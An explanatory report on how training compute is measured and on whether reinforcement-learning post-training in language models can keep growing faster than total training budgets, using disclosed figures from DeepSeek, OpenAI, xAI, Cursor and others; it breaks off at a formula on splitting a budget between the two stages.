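# Diminishing returns to post-training compute, and how long training compute can keep growing

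## Training compute and its two stages

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after that, such as teaching it to follow instructions and solve problems. Both stages run on specialised chips, and the usual measure of a training run's size is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations those chips carry out.

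Most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until new techniques arrived around September 2024, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Developers then began to expand post-training very quickly, and their models improved a great deal. How long this can last depends partly on budgets, because post-training can grow much faster than the total training budget only while it is a small part of it.

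### Counting operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers write totals as powers of ten, with 1e26 FLOP meaning 10 to the power 26. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e26 is two orders of magnitude larger than 1e24.

A model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. When the model processes a token, it uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. This is the forward pass. To learn from the token, the computer then works back through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4 operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a large database of AI models, gives the resulting rule:

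training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13, or 3.8e25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compares that figure with a detailed count that includes the extra computation for long texts. The detailed count is 4.06e25 FLOP, about 6% more.

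Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, the rule includes only the active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token.

Outsiders often know neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens. They can still estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 1e15 operations a second at its peak in a 16-bit number format. A hundred thousand of them running for 100 days at 40% of peak would deliver about 3.5e26 FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak, according to Epoch AI, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.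 Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models that allowed both kinds of estimate.

### Pre-training

Pre-training uses hardware efficiently as long as there is text left to train on. The text already contains each token the model has to predict, so nobody has to grade the predictions, and every token yields a correction. Because the text exists in advance, chips can also work on many tokens at once.

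Researchers track progress in pretraining with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. This loss falls predictably as compute increases, and the formulas that describe the relationship are called scaling laws.

Loss is a poor measure of progress in post-training, though, because a model can become much better at mathematics without becoming any better at predicting web pages. Researchers instead compare finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so models can still be compared when a single benchmark becomes too easy. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

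### Post-training, and one step of reinforcement learning

The simplest kind of post-training is fine-tuning on examples. People or other models write good answers, and the model learns to predict them just as it learned to predict web text. The 6-operations rule still applies, and fine-tuning takes little compute mainly because there are few examples.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently, because the model produces its own training material. The form that matters most here is reasoning training: RL on problems with checkable answers, which teaches the model to write out a long chain of thought before it commits to a reply. In a common version, one step goes like this:

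1. The developer draws a batch of problems, and the model writes several attempts at each. Researchers call these attempts rollouts.
2. A checker scores every attempt. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one; for a programming task it runs the code against tests.
3. The training program compares the attempts at each problem and adjusts the weights, so that the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.

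At the next step, the updated model generates new attempts. Old attempts quickly become less useful because they reflect how an earlier version of the model behaved.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a small model with 14 billion parameters, is an example of how to estimate the compute used in a post-training run. Each step used 8 attempts at each of 64 problems, or 512 attempts. Epoch AI assumed an average length of 10,000 tokens per attempt, read off a graph, which gives about 5 million tokens per step and 460 million over the run's 90 steps. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the total is roughly 4e19 FLOP. Those 6 operations cover only the update, however. Generating the attempts requires a separate forward pass, which adds 2 operations, so 8 is the better multiplier and the total rises to about 5e19 FLOP.

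By that count, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, but it takes a much larger share of the time. A model has to write its tokens in order, since each one depends on those before it, and for every new token the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again. Much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle meanwhile. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that RL achieves 5–20% of the chips' peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pre-training, and their appendix goes as low as 1–10% for RL. If, for illustration, generation runs at 5% of peak and the update at 30%, generation takes two thirds of the chip time.

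Discarding attempts further raises the proportion of compute used for generation. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, comparing them provides nothing to train on, but the developer has already used compute to generate them. If all attempts are the same length, a developer who generates 100 and trains on 10 uses 200 operations per parameter on generation for every 60 on the update. The ratio was much higher for AlphaGo Zero, an older system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and searched through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4e13 FLOP to generate a move and 1e11 to train on it, a ratio of more than 500 to 1.

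The compute needed for an attempt rises at least in proportion to its length. An attempt of 50,000 tokens takes at least five times as much compute as one of 10,000 but still yields only one score. Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, also takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the simple 6-operations rule starts to fail above about 100,000 tokens. A few very long attempts can also hold up a whole batch unless the developer lets generation and updating overlap.

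### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

*Post-training compute* is the compute of the second stage for one model, including the attempts it generates during RL.

*Training compute* is the total compute used in one model's final run, including both pre-training and post-training. The post-training share, written *s*, is post-training compute divided by this total. Some authors divide by pre-training compute instead. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL used about 20% as much compute as pre-training, which makes *s* about 17%. Erben and colleagues cite the same estimate as 20% of total training compute. This difference matters little when post-training is that small, but it grows with post-training's share. When the two stages use equal compute, *s* is 50% and the other ratio is 100%.

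*Research compute* is all the compute a developer uses to build models, including experiments, failed runs and synthetic data as well as the final runs. It is much larger than training compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the actual operations is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do. Research compute and training compute can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5, experiments included, probably took more.

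Research compute excludes inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer users and which rises with the length of the answers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

*The world's stock of AI chips* is a capacity, while training compute is an amount of work done. Analysts express the stock in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the stock had exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the chips then in operation by Epoch AI's estimate. A developer's training runs can grow faster than the world's stock if the developer takes a larger share of the chips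 or moves chips from experiments to final runs, but neither shift can continue indefinitely.

### Growth factors and doubling times

Some authors describe growth by a yearly factor and others by a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

For growth of 5× a year, the doubling time is 12 × log 2 ÷ log 5 months, or 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, which is 5.2 months. The base-ten logarithm of the yearly growth factor *g* is also the number of orders of magnitude gained per year.

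| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 1,000× (10× every four months) | 1.2 months | 3.00 |

The last row has some basis, since Epoch AI mentions 10× every four months as one estimate of how fast post-training compute could grow in 2025.

### What belongs in the count

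A model's training compute depends on which operations are counted, and developers decline to publish the figure. The definition matters under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so places extra duties on its developer, once its training has used more than 1e25 FLOP. Somebody therefore had to decide which operations count toward that threshold.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, is the hardest part of training compute to account for. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, counts the operations used to generate such data unless the data is publicly available. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the operations for all 100. Erben and colleagues, advising on the same law, would exclude data that another developer could reuse and include data that depends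 on the current state of the model in training, such as the attempts in RL.

Neither approach counts the compute used to train the model that wrote the data, which can be far larger than the compute used to write it. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters took 1e26 FLOP to train. Generating 100 billion tokens for a smaller model to learn from takes 2 × 1e12 × 1e11, or 2e23 FLOP. Only that 2e23 is added to the smaller model's count, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, raises the same problem, and the European Commission explicitly excludes the larger model's training compute in that case. Including it would be little better, because the same large model may serve millions of customers and help train a dozen other models, and adding its full training compute to each model's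 total would count the same operations many times.

The boundary between training and use is also unclear, because inference can produce training data. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines a loop in which a model uses a lot of compute to work through problems and its developer trains a successor on the results. Public data don't show whether developers run such a loop at scale, but falling inference prices make it steadily cheaper to try.

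Number formats complicate estimates of training compute. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving of the length roughly doubles the operations they perform per second. By convention, every operation counts equally whatever its format. This is acceptable because, at equal FLOP, a 32-bit run produces a model only marginally better than a 16-bit run does. But estimates from chip time depend on which format's speed is used. Nvidia reported that the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model took 140,000 H100-hours, with the attempts generated in 8-bit format and the updates made in 16-bit. Epoch AI estimated about 1.5e23 FLOP for this stage, using the 16-bit peak speed and 30% utilisation. Using the 8-bit peak would double that figure, while a utilisation of 10%, well within Denain and Wu's range for RL, would cut it to a third.

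A strong benchmark score is weak evidence of how much post-training compute a model received, because the model may have learned from another model's reasoning. Before Llama-Nemotron's RL stage, Nvidia fine-tuned it on chains of reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft did the same for Phi-4-reasoning with output from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models then scored well after RL stages that used less than 1% as much compute as their pre-training. Much of the compute-intensive work of learning to reason through problems had already happened when DeepSeek and OpenAI trained their own models. For most leading models, the developers have published little other evidence of post-training compute.

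## The argument, and how small post-training was

The argument for diminishing returns starts from how little compute post-training used in 2024. It has five premises:

1. Until late 2024, post-training used a tiny share of training compute.
2. Developers then increased post-training compute far faster than total training compute.
3. Post-training is part of the total, so once it makes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total does.
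4. Much of the improvement in AI models since late 2024 depended on this fast growth in post-training compute.
5. Total training compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate either, because chips, power and money limit it.

If all five premises are true, progress should slow once post-training takes up a large share of training compute, and slow again when total training compute grows more slowly. Premise 3 is arithmetic, but the others are claims about what developers have done or will be able to do, and developers publish little about either. Premise 4 is especially hard to check because developers were also improving their algorithms and data, and their models were writing longer answers.

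### Two limits on growth

In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that post-training compute probably could not keep growing at its current rate "for much more than a year". It was growing so fast that tripling it would soon mean roughly tripling the whole training budget. The same article expected growth in total training compute to pick up again, because OpenAI was adding chips faster than it was enlarging its training runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

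The limit in premise 5 applies to all compute, whatever developers use it for. By May 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to add more. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of this capacity, so they could still take a larger share.

An example shows how the two limits differ. Suppose post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, or 1,000× a year, while total training compute grows 4× a year. Once post-training makes up most of the total, its growth has to fall to about 4× a year, even if every chip factory and power plant opens on schedule and the total keeps growing as fast as before. If a shortage of money later cuts the total's growth to 2× a year, post-training growth also slows to about 2×.

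### Estimates from the first reasoning models

In May 2025 Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, collected the public evidence on how much compute developers were using for reasoning training. OpenAI had disclosed only that its reasoning model o3 used ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1. That figure came from a graph, shown at o3's launch, of training compute against scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

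The presenters did not say whether the graph showed total training compute or reasoning training alone. Josh You inferred that it showed reasoning training, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little training in total would almost certainly fail at competition mathematics. The written announcement supports this reading, since OpenAI (2025) wrote in a passage about reinforcement learning that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute.

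Tenfold growth every four months is a natural extrapolation from o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart. But it relies on only one pair of models, and the time between their releases may differ from the time between their training runs.

To estimate the absolute amount, Josh You used DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1. Ege Erdil had estimated in the same newsletter that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL, which took 6e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, gives 37 billion active parameters for the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and 14.8 trillion tokens for its pre-training. At 8 operations per parameter per token, 2 trillion tokens of RL take 5.9e23 FLOP. Pre-training, at 6 operations, took 3.3e24 FLOP. By this estimate, RL used 18% as much compute as pre-training, which Epoch AI rounds to 20%.

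R1's RL compute is only a rough guide to o1's. OpenAI charged much more for o1's answers, which suggests a larger model and so more compute per token of RL. DeepSeek had fewer chips and more reason to save compute, but OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so it may have been more efficient.

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less compute for RL, about 0.4% and less than 0.01% of their pre-training compute, respectively. Nvidia disclosed its chip-hours and Microsoft disclosed its number of training steps, which Epoch AI converted into FLOP using its own assumptions. Both models had first learned from other models' reasoning, so these figures provide little evidence of how much RL compute o1 or o3 needed.

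Josh You also quoted a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the RL stage was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions. He may have been describing particular models or just giving an example, but he clearly thought that nobody had yet spent hundreds of millions. At the prices DeepSeek paid, that much would buy more than 1e26 FLOP, about the compute used in the largest training runs at the time.

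Epoch AI concluded that reasoning training for o1, and most likely o3, was still smaller than the largest training runs, but probably by less than three orders of magnitude. If reasoning training grows tenfold every four months, it gains three orders of magnitude a year, while total training compute, growing about 4× a year, gains 0.6. The gap then shrinks by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap of two orders would close in ten months and a gap of three in fifteen. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to catch up with the largest runs by 2026 if it kept growing at that rate.

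### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek later published the chip-hours used for R1, which show that the estimate of 6e23 FLOP was too high. RL for R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), compared with 2.8 million for the base model, so the post-training share was about 5%. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same arithmetic speed. Even at full 16-bit speed throughout, these chips would have performed only 5.3e23 operations in that time. If DeepSeek used them as efficiently in RL as in pre-training, which is a generous assumption, RL used about 1.8e23 FLOP.

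About two thirds of those hours went into R1-Zero, a preliminary model that DeepSeek trained with RL alone. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 hours, or 3.75% of pre-training. Counting R1-Zero as an experiment leaves roughly 47,000 hours for R1's own post-training, under 2% of the total.

This correction strengthens premise 1 but barely affects the forecast. Starting from 1.8e23 FLOP instead of 6e23 widens the gap by half an order of magnitude, which takes less than three extra months to close at 2.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the starting amount matters much less than how long the growth lasts.

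Post-training was even smaller before reasoning training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours for post-training out of 2.788 million, or about 0.2%, which is less than the typical 1%. That count excludes the training of an R1-series model that DeepSeek used to help teach V3 to reason.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It outperformed GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, but Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% of peak speed, that comes to between 9e25 and 4e26 FLOP.

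Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let developers cut pre-training compute by roughly ten times without losing performance. Its example assumes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With reasoning training, OpenAI could match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, and post-training's share would rise from 1% to 9%. The tenfold figure is rough, based on limited data, and varies by benchmark.

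The saving explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 and presumably got an even better model, but Epoch AI suggests that it lacked the time. Scaling up RL takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model because the model has to work through every task it trains on. It also takes many suitable tasks, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could in the time available. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

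SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, goes further, reporting that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its models improved through post-training alone. If this is right, it is strong evidence for premise 4, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute. In the May 2025 article, Epoch AI acknowledged that better data and algorithms might account for most of the progress in reasoning models.

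Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, also thought that developers had turned to reasoning because it was the cheaper way to improve. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes him as writing that pre-training "isn't dead" and is waiting for reasoning "to catch up to log-linear returns". Returns are log-linear when multiplying compute by a fixed factor always adds the same gain. On this view, developers will go back to larger pre-training runs once the unusually cheap gains from reasoning training are gone.

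Total training compute was growing slowly in the meantime, at least for the best models. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 1.6× a year. The largest runs grew by 5× a year over the same period, but they did not always produce the best models. Post-training compute therefore outgrew total training compute by even more than the trend in the largest runs suggests.

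### Disclosures since mid-2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the boldest statement about post-training in July 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company wrote that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with over ten times as much compute as before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the comparison was with Grok 3, the previous model.

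These statements allow a rough estimate of post-training's share of training compute. If RL used as many operations as pre-training, the share for Grok 4 was 50%. If Grok 3 had the same amount of pre-training and a tenth as much RL, its share was already 9%. But "scale" may refer to chip time, and RL uses chips less efficiently. If RL ran at 10% of peak speed and pre-training at 30%, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu of Epoch AI assume, equal chip time would make Grok 4's share 25%.

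Musk said at the launch that xAI had increased training compute tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, according to R&D World. The second increase is hard to reconcile with RL "at pretraining scale" unless Musk was referring only to RL compute. If pre-training compute stayed the same and RL compute grew from a tenth of that amount to match it, total compute would grow by a factor of only 1.8. Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, added that Grok 4 had received ten times more RL compute than any rival model, but no rival had published a figure to check this against. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's statements were too vague to support a precise figure.

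In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10% of pre-training compute, or at least 9% of the total. The meaning of "pre-training" is unclear here, because V3.2 started from an existing model and trained on only about 0.95 trillion further tokens. If it covers only those tokens, 10% would be far less compute than R1 received, but DeepSeek presents V3.2 as an increase in post-training. If it refers to V3's original pre-training, 10% is more than 266,000 chip-hours, at least 1.8 times R1's total. That increase took about eleven months, so unless DeepSeek went well beyond its stated minimum, its post-training compute grew much more slowly than OpenAI's did between o1 and o3.

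*DeepSeek-V3.2* also lists too little post-training compute as one of three reasons openly released models lag behind closed ones. This suggests that closed developers were using more, but DeepSeek could see only their results, not their budgets.

DeepSeek's next model shows how hard it is to raise post-training's share of compute when pre-training grows too. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its pre-training took 9.7e24 FLOP, about three times as much as V3's, so DeepSeek would have had to triple post-training to keep that share at 10%. DeepSeek also trained a separate expert model for each area, such as mathematics or programming, and then trained a single model to imitate them all, so a count of post-training compute that covers only the final model leaves out most of the RL.

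*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a smaller model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and methods. Training the model would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour, which works out to about 1.4 million chip-hours. Post-training took about nine days, including the time spent running each stage several times to find good settings. For the follow-up, Olmo 3.1 Think, the RL stage took four weeks on 200 chips, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That is 134,000 chip-hours, about a tenth of Olmo 3's total.

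Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has disclosed the highest share of compute used for post-training. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold on the same pre-trained model as Composer 1, until post-training used more compute than pre-training. If post-training only just overtook pre-training, Composer 1's RL had used about 5% as much compute as pre-training, so the share rose from about 5% to over 50% within a few months. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a Cursor chart in which Cursor's own training accounts for 85% of the compute, though some of that may be further pre-training on code.

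The table collects these figures. Shares based on chip-hours or cost probably overstate post-training's share of operations, because RL uses chips less efficiently.

| Model | Post-training compute | Post-training share (*s*) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 H800-hours | 0.2% | Disclosed |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 1e20 FLOP (RL only) | Under 0.01% | Inferred from training steps |
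| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 1.5e23 FLOP (RL only) | 0.4% | Inferred from disclosed hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 H800-hours | 5% | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 266,000 H800-hours, if measured against V3 | Over 9% | Ratio disclosed |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | About 134,000 chip-hours (RL only) | About 10% | Calculated from disclosed time and chips |
| Grok 4 | "Pretraining scale" | Perhaps 25–50% | Inferred from a vague statement |
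| Composer 1.5 | More than pre-training | Over 50% | Ratio disclosed |
| Composer 2.5 | Not disclosed | Up to 85% | Second-hand account of a chart |
| o1 and o3 | o3 about ten times o1 | Unknown | Ratio disclosed |

Premise 1 holds for every model in the table from before reasoning training began or from its first months, although for o1 this is an inference. Premise 2 is well supported, since OpenAI, xAI and Cursor each reported at least a tenfold increase from one model to the next. Khatri and colleagues also cite the increases at OpenAI and xAI, but their source is the companies' own announcements, so this isn't independent evidence.

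Cursor's high share is weak evidence of how close OpenAI or Anthropic is to the limit. Cursor started from a model that another company had already paid to pre-train, in a run much smaller than the largest ones. Its post-training compute could therefore exceed the model's pre-training compute at a cost that would be a tiny fraction of OpenAI's budget. Cursor later announced, when it released Composer 2.5, that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

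## When tripling post-training compute triples the whole budget

Suppose a model's training used *C* FLOP in total, and post-training made up a share *s* of that. The developer now multiplies post-training by *k* and leaves pre-training alone. Pre-training still takes (1 − *s*)*C*, post-training takes *ksC*, and the sum is

new total = *C* × (1 + *s*(*k* − 1))

How much scaling up post-training adds to the total compute budget therefore depends on post-training's current share. Tripling post-training compute adds 2% to the total if its share is 1%, which a developer would hardly notice, but doubles the total if its share is 50%.

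| Starting share (*s*) | Total after tripling post-training | Total after a tenfold increase | Most that post-training can grow in a year if the total grows 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02× | 1.09× | 301× |
| 10% | 1.2× | 1.9× | 31× |
| 50% | 2× | 5.5× | 7× |
| 90% | 2.8× | 9.1× | 4.3× |

The last column gives the largest *k* possible if the total can grow 4×, which is 1 + 3/*s* by the same formula. Suppose a developer starts with post-training at 1% of its compute, freezes pre-training and puts every additional operation into post-training. Post-training can grow 301-fold in the first year. Its share is then 75%, so it can grow only fivefold in the second year and 4.2-fold in the third. Its growth slows even though the total grows 4× each year and there is no shortage of chips or money.

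The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same arithmetic in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). If the RL in o1 brought total training compute to 1.01 times that of pre-training alone, ten times as much RL for o3 would bring it to only 1.1 times. Once RL compute matches pre-training compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by about nine. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase, starting from the point where RL matches pre-training, would multiply the total by about 500,000.

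### Whether pre-training stays fixed

Epoch AI wrote that tripling post-training "will soon be akin to tripling the entire compute budget". If pre-training stays fixed, the total nearly triples only if post-training's initial share of it, *s*, is close to 100%. For the total to grow even 2.7 times, post-training would already have to be 85% of it, or 5.7 times as much compute as pre-training. But if the developer has to increase pre-training in proportion to post-training, the total triples whatever the share is.

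There is good evidence that developers have left pre-training alone for several releases in a row. Pre-training loss is useful here because it doesn't depend on the RL stage, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). His article includes the company's own loss curve. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests, so better text prediction doesn't explain their improvement.

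Over a longer period, pre-training has continued to improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used figures that OpenAI published for 13 models and found that its pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't prove that OpenAI spent more compute on pre-training, because better algorithms and data can also lower the loss. But it seems unlikely, given this result, that OpenAI has settled on one base model and will put all future growth in compute into RL.

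A larger base model also increases the compute needed for RL. The appendix of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives a formula in which RL compute is proportional to the number of parameters, the number of problems, the number of attempts at each problem and the length of each attempt. If a developer triples the parameters and repeats the same RL run, the run uses three times as much compute, although the model trains on no additional attempts. Pre-training on the same text also uses three times as much compute, so the total triples.

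It is therefore reasonable to assume that pre-training compute stays fixed across a series of models built on the same base, in which case tripling post-training compute increases the total budget by somewhat less than Epoch AI's sentence suggests. Over several years, it is more plausible that pre-training compute grows in proportion to post-training compute, because developers also train new base models that are larger or better.

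### Epoch AI's example, continued

In Epoch AI's GPT-4.5 example, reasoning training cuts the cost of pre-training from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. Post-training's share of the total therefore rises to 9% even though post-training spending hasn't grown.

Suppose the developer keeps the $20 million base model and scales up post-training tenfold at a time:

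| Post-training | Pre-training | Total | Post-training share | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20 million | $22 million | 9% | |
| $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | 50% | 1.8× |
| $200 million | $20 million | $220 million | 91% | 5.5× |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $2.02 billion | 99% | 9.2× |

A tenfold increase in post-training compute makes the two stages equal in cost. But the total is then $40 million, a fifth of what the developer had been willing to spend on the original model. The developer could multiply post-training compute by 91 before the total reached the original $202 million.

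Post-training compute can keep growing fast even when it is already a high share of the total, but further growth then raises the total by almost the same proportion. A developer with a small base model, such as Cursor, may have plenty of room for that. The fast growth ends when post-training compute approaches the size of the largest run the developer can afford.

The example depends heavily on the tenfold saving, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how much more pre-training a non-reasoning model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. Epoch fitted a curve of benchmark score against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely base. The ratio was about 9× on GPQA diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Similar comparisons, including one between Claude 3.5 and 3.7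 Sonnet, ranged from 1× to 100×, with 10× as the central estimate.

The size of the saving determines how soon post-training catches up with pre-training. With a saving of 1×, pre-training stays at $200 million and post-training needs two tenfold increases to match it. With a saving of 100×, pre-training falls to $2 million and the two stages already cost the same. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so part of the saving comes from spending more on inference rather than from training.

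### How long post-training takes to catch up

The time to parity follows from two growth rates. Let pre-training start at *P* and grow by *p* orders of magnitude a year, while post-training starts at *R* and grows by *r* orders a year. After *t* years they are equal when *R* × 10^(*rt*) = *P* × 10^(*pt*). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*t* = log(*P*/*R*) ÷ (*r* − *p*)

The numerator is the initial gap in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is how many orders of magnitude the gap shrinks each year. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows 10× every four months, while pre-training compute grows 4× a year, the gap closes in 2 ÷ (3 − 0.6) years, or ten months.

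Epoch AI allowed for tenfold growth in post-training compute every three to five months. The table adds a much slower case, 10× a year, and assumes in every case that pre-training compute grows 4× a year. These rates are illustrative, since no leading developer has published both.

| Growth in post-training | Starting at 10% of pre-training | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× every 3 months | 3.5 months | 7 months | 11 months |
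| 10× every 4 months | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 10× every 5 months | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |
| 10× a year | 2.5 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |

If post-training compute grows 10× every four months, a tenfold error in the starting ratio moves the date by only five months. Slowing that growth to 10× a year, which is still very fast, moves the date by years.

RL compute can't have kept growing 10× every four months until now. Suppose o1 used only 1e23 FLOP for RL, less than either estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and o3 used ten times as much. Five more tenfold increases in the twenty months from o3's release in April 2025 to December 2026 would have brought RL to 1e29 FLOP, 250 times the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5's entire training run. Either post-training has already caught up with the rest of the budget, or something else slowed its growth first.

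The table assumes that pre-training keeps growing at 4× a year, so the total grows faster than that as post-training catches up. If the total can grow only 4× a year, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude, compute runs short sooner. Post-training that makes up a share *s* of the total and grows by *r* orders of magnitude a year accounts for *s* × *r* of the total's growth. At 3 orders of magnitude a year, it accounts for all 0.6 once its share reaches 20%. After that, the developer has to cut pre-training to keep post-training growing at the same rate. Starting from a 1% share, post-training reaches 20% after six and a half months, and after ten months it would leave no compute for pre-training.

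No developer would skip pretraining, because post-training needs a pretrained model to build on. Growth in post-training compute therefore has to slow well before it matches pretraining compute, unless the developer started with unused room in its budget, as in Epoch AI's $22 million example.

### The best split of a budget

How far post-training should grow depends on what each stage contributes. The simplest assumption is that both have log-linear returns:

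performance = *a* log(pre-training) + *b* log(post-training)

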